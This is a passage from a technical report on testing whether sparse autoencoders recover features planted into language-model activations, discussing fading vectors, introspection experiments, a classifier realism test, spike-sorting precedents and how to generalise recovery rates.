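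Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training interventions to land near the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On a synthetic task, this lowered the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the network uses only the pathways it uses on natural activations. The method also doesn't directly apply to an arbitrary planted feature, because there are no natural activations with that feature to average.

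### Vectors that fade

A vector inserted in a running model may weaken before it reaches the layer where the experimenter trains the SAE. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to activations in Llama-3.1-8B and compared each later layer with an unaltered run. They report that the component of the difference along the inserted vector decayed exponentially, and that the two sets of activations became more similar in direction.

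The second measurement is ambiguous by itself. If activations grow longer in later layers, an inserted vector of constant size will affect their direction less and less. The decay along the vector is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the activation's length. But Hahami and colleagues didn't measure whether natural features decay in the same way. A model might routinely remove information it no longer uses, in which case decay wouldn't distinguish planted features from natural ones.

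If a planted vector fades as it passes through later layers, recovery would look harder than it is. For example, if each layer removed 10% of a vector inserted at layer 6 with strength 5, its strength at layer 10 would be 3.3. An SAE that missed it there might still find features of strength 5. The experimenter should measure the vector's remaining strength at layer 10 and use that value, not the original 5, to fit the detection limit.

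### Why detection by the model is not recovery

Researchers have also asked language models whether they notice inserted vectors. This sounds like a test of recovery, but it measures something else.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the largest such experiment found for this report, on Gemma3-27B. For each of 500 words, the experimenters took the activation for the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They multiplied the resulting vector by four, inserted it at layer 37 of 62, told the model that they might be injecting a thought, and asked whether it detected one. They ran 100 trials per word.

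On average, the model reported detecting the vector in 38.2% of trials, but the rate varied widely between words. It was at least 90% for 55 words, including "Garlic", and zero for 63, including "Silk" and "Mirrors". The model never reported a vector in trials without one. The vectors had different lengths because only the multiplier was fixed, but further analysis ruled out length as the explanation for the variation between words.

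A vector can affect the model even when the rate is zero. In one trial with "Mirrors", the model denied detecting anything but mentioned thinking about "the inherent limitations of self-perception". The study found that noticing a vector and naming its concept depend on largely different mechanisms. Some parts of the model promote "no" as the default answer, and the model reports a vector only when other parts suppress them.

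Changes that have little to do with the vector can change the detection rate. At a multiplier of 2, removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose to 7.3%. The version of Gemma without post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) produced reports of detecting a vector about as often when none was present as when one was.

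The wording of the question matters too. Hahami and colleagues found that Llama's apparent success on yes-or-no questions came entirely from a general shift towards "yes". The inserted vectors shifted its answers almost exactly as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. But when Llama had to identify which of ten sentences contained the vector, it was correct up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

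An SAE learns a direction from many examples rather than answering a question, and the experimenter compares that direction and its firing with the record of what was planted. An SAE could therefore recover a vector even if the model always answers "no" when asked whether it detects one, as long as the vector was strong and frequent enough in the training data. Conversely, a model's answer might report a vector that occurred only once, which an SAE could not learn.

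In hybrid tests in a running model, directions inserted with the same multiplier can have very different effects, as the unequal detection rates show. The experimenter should therefore test many directions before drawing conclusions about how the model treats planted features.

### A classifier test for realism

Simply testing whether a classifier can tell planted activations from clean ones does not measure realism, because the classifier will just detect the planted feature. In the running example with an even background, a feature of strength 5 would let it pick the planted token from a pair more than 99.9% of the time. A strong natural feature would be just as easy to detect.

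A better version has four steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of tokens on which the planted feature does and doesn't fire.
2. Remove the component along v from all of them.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and measure its accuracy on held-out tokens.
4. Do the same for natural latents of similar strength and firing rate, removing each latent's decoder direction in step 2.

If planted features are realistic in this respect, the classifier should be about as accurate on them as on natural latents. Its accuracy on natural latents should be well above 50%, because the rest of the activation contains clues to their presence. If features instead fire by coin flip in stored activations, the planted and clean groups have the same distribution once the component along v is removed, so no classifier can do better than 50%. A test that required the groups to be indistinguishable would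 therefore pass the least realistic firing pattern.

Equal classifier accuracy on planted and natural features wouldn't prove that the planted ones are realistic. A classifier can reach the same accuracy for different reasons, and a linear one may not detect curved structure that affects how an SAE trains. The comparison also relies on natural latents that an SAE has already found. Features that SAEs miss may be different, and the hybrid test is meant to study those missed features.

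We found no published example of this test for planted SAE features. The nearest equivalent may be the comparison by Grant and colleagues, who used the *Earth Mover's Distance*, the smallest average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. This measure would be almost useless for rare planted features if it were computed over a whole dataset. A feature of strength 5 that fires on one token in 1,000 changes the distance by at most 0.005, while two host activations in the running example are typically about 40 apart. The experimenter would have to compare only the tokens on which the feature fires.

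An experimenter who inserts the vector into a running model should also apply the classifier to later layers. The length test mentioned earlier relies on growth from layer to layer, so an activation that looks normal at the insertion layer may look abnormal in later ones.

### A precedent in spike sorting

Neuroscientists have used hybrid data for a similar problem. An electrode in the brain records brief voltage spikes from many neurons at once, and *spike sorting* software works out which spikes came from the same neuron. Checking the software requires knowing the true answer for at least some neurons.

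Researchers can check a spike sorter's output by recording a neuron with a second probe inside it or right beside it. These paired recordings are difficult to make and typically provide one known neuron each, according to *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*. Simulations can provide many more, but adding spikes to Gaussian noise fails to reproduce important features of real recordings, according to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*. As a compromise, researchers make hybrid recordings by adding known spikes to a real recording.

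In *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, researchers ran their own software, Kilosort4, on a real recording and selected neurons whose spikes had little contamination from others. They computed each neuron's average waveform and added 100 of these waveforms back into the same recording, eight recording sites above or below the original position. The added spikes came at random intervals averaging about half a second, but their rate rose and fell with the activity of the surrounding recording.

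These choices suggest ways to improve planted features. Moving a real waveform preserves its shape, much as rotating borrowed decoder directions preserves the angles between them. A simple way to make planted features less independent of the host is to let their firing rate follow local activity, for example by having them fire more often in passages where more natural latents are active.

The spike-sorting precedent also has documented limits. Electrodes can drift relative to the brain during a recording, which changes the shape of real spikes. Added waveforms would have to drift in the same way, so the Kilosort4 group used recordings with little drift. Their results may therefore apply less well to recordings with a lot of drift. Similarly, an SAE test that plants features with fixed directions may reveal little about how SAEs handle features whose directions depend on context.

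Adding too many spikes changes the recording that researchers want to preserve. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* recommends adding only a limited number to each recording, and notes that many runs may then be needed to find significant differences. The same trade-off is why planted features are spread over many SAEs.

Directions borrowed from a sparse autoencoder's decoder can't represent the features that the autoencoder always misses. Spike-sorting tests have the same selection problem when they use waveforms from neurons that Kilosort4 had already found, because those waveforms can't represent the neurons it always misses.

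Spike sorting has two advantages over SAE research. Voltages from different neurons add together, whereas the additive model of features is a hypothesis. Researchers can also check hybrid results against paired recordings, although these cover only a few dozen neurons. Language-model features have no equivalent of a paired recording.

### From planted features to natural ones

If an SAE recovers 90% of planted features at a given strength and firing rate, can a researcher conclude that it also recovers about 90% of natural features with the same strength and rate?

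The best argument for this conclusion is that an SAE receives only activations, so its training doesn't depend on where a vector came from. If a natural and a planted feature have the same statistical relationship to everything else in the data, the SAE has the same chance of learning each. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to identify a statistical difference that affects learning, and the experimenter can then build that difference into the planted features and measure its effect. The hybrid test keeps the real activations as background, so it includes sources of difficulty that nobody has thought to model.

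The opposing argument is that researchers can match planted features only to natural features that have already been found. Undiscovered features may have been missed because they vary in direction, always occur with another feature, or differ in some way nobody has considered. Matching strength and firing rate doesn't address any of these possibilities. Researchers also can't measure the strength of an undiscovered feature, so they don't know which part of the detection curve applies to it.

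Reviews of synthetic tests support this caution. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* says that such comparisons "establish recovery for the chosen generator". Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise say that the synthetic comparison of TopK with Group Bias Adaptation doesn't measure how well rare linguistic features are recovered. A hybrid test uses real activations as the background, but the experimenter still generates the features.

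How much this matters depends on the result. Return to the researcher who searches an SAE for a latent that responds to some rare property and finds none. If π is the probability, before the search, that the model has the feature, and r is the chance that the SAE would recover it, then the probability that the model has it despite the failed search is

π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + 1 − π)

With π = 0.5, the results are:

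| Chance of recovering the natural feature | Probability that the model has it anyway |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

If the SAE recovers 90% of planted features but only 50% of comparable natural ones, the researcher would estimate a 9% chance of having missed something when the actual chance was 33%. If it recovers only 10% of planted features, the exact figure for natural ones hardly matters unless it is much higher.

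Most of the differences make planted features easier to recover than natural ones, so low recovery of planted features is safer to generalise from than high recovery. But clues from the text could make some natural features much easier to detect. An experimenter who finds low recovery with planted features that fire at random should therefore repeat the test with features whose firing depends on the text before concluding that the SAE misses natural features too.

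An experimenter could also test the inference on properties with known labels. They could choose 50, such as whether a token is inside a quotation or a line of code, and estimate each one's strength and firing rate from the activations. The detection curve for planted features then predicts how many of the 50 should have a matching latent in the SAE. If it predicts 40 but only 20 have one, the 95% interval for the true recovery rate is about 28–54%, well below the predicted 80%, so the curve overestimates recovery for properties of this kind.

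A mismatch could mean that the SAE missed the features, or that the model doesn't represent those properties as single directions. Agreement would be reassuring, but only for properties that people can name and label. Rare features that nobody has thought of could still behave differently.
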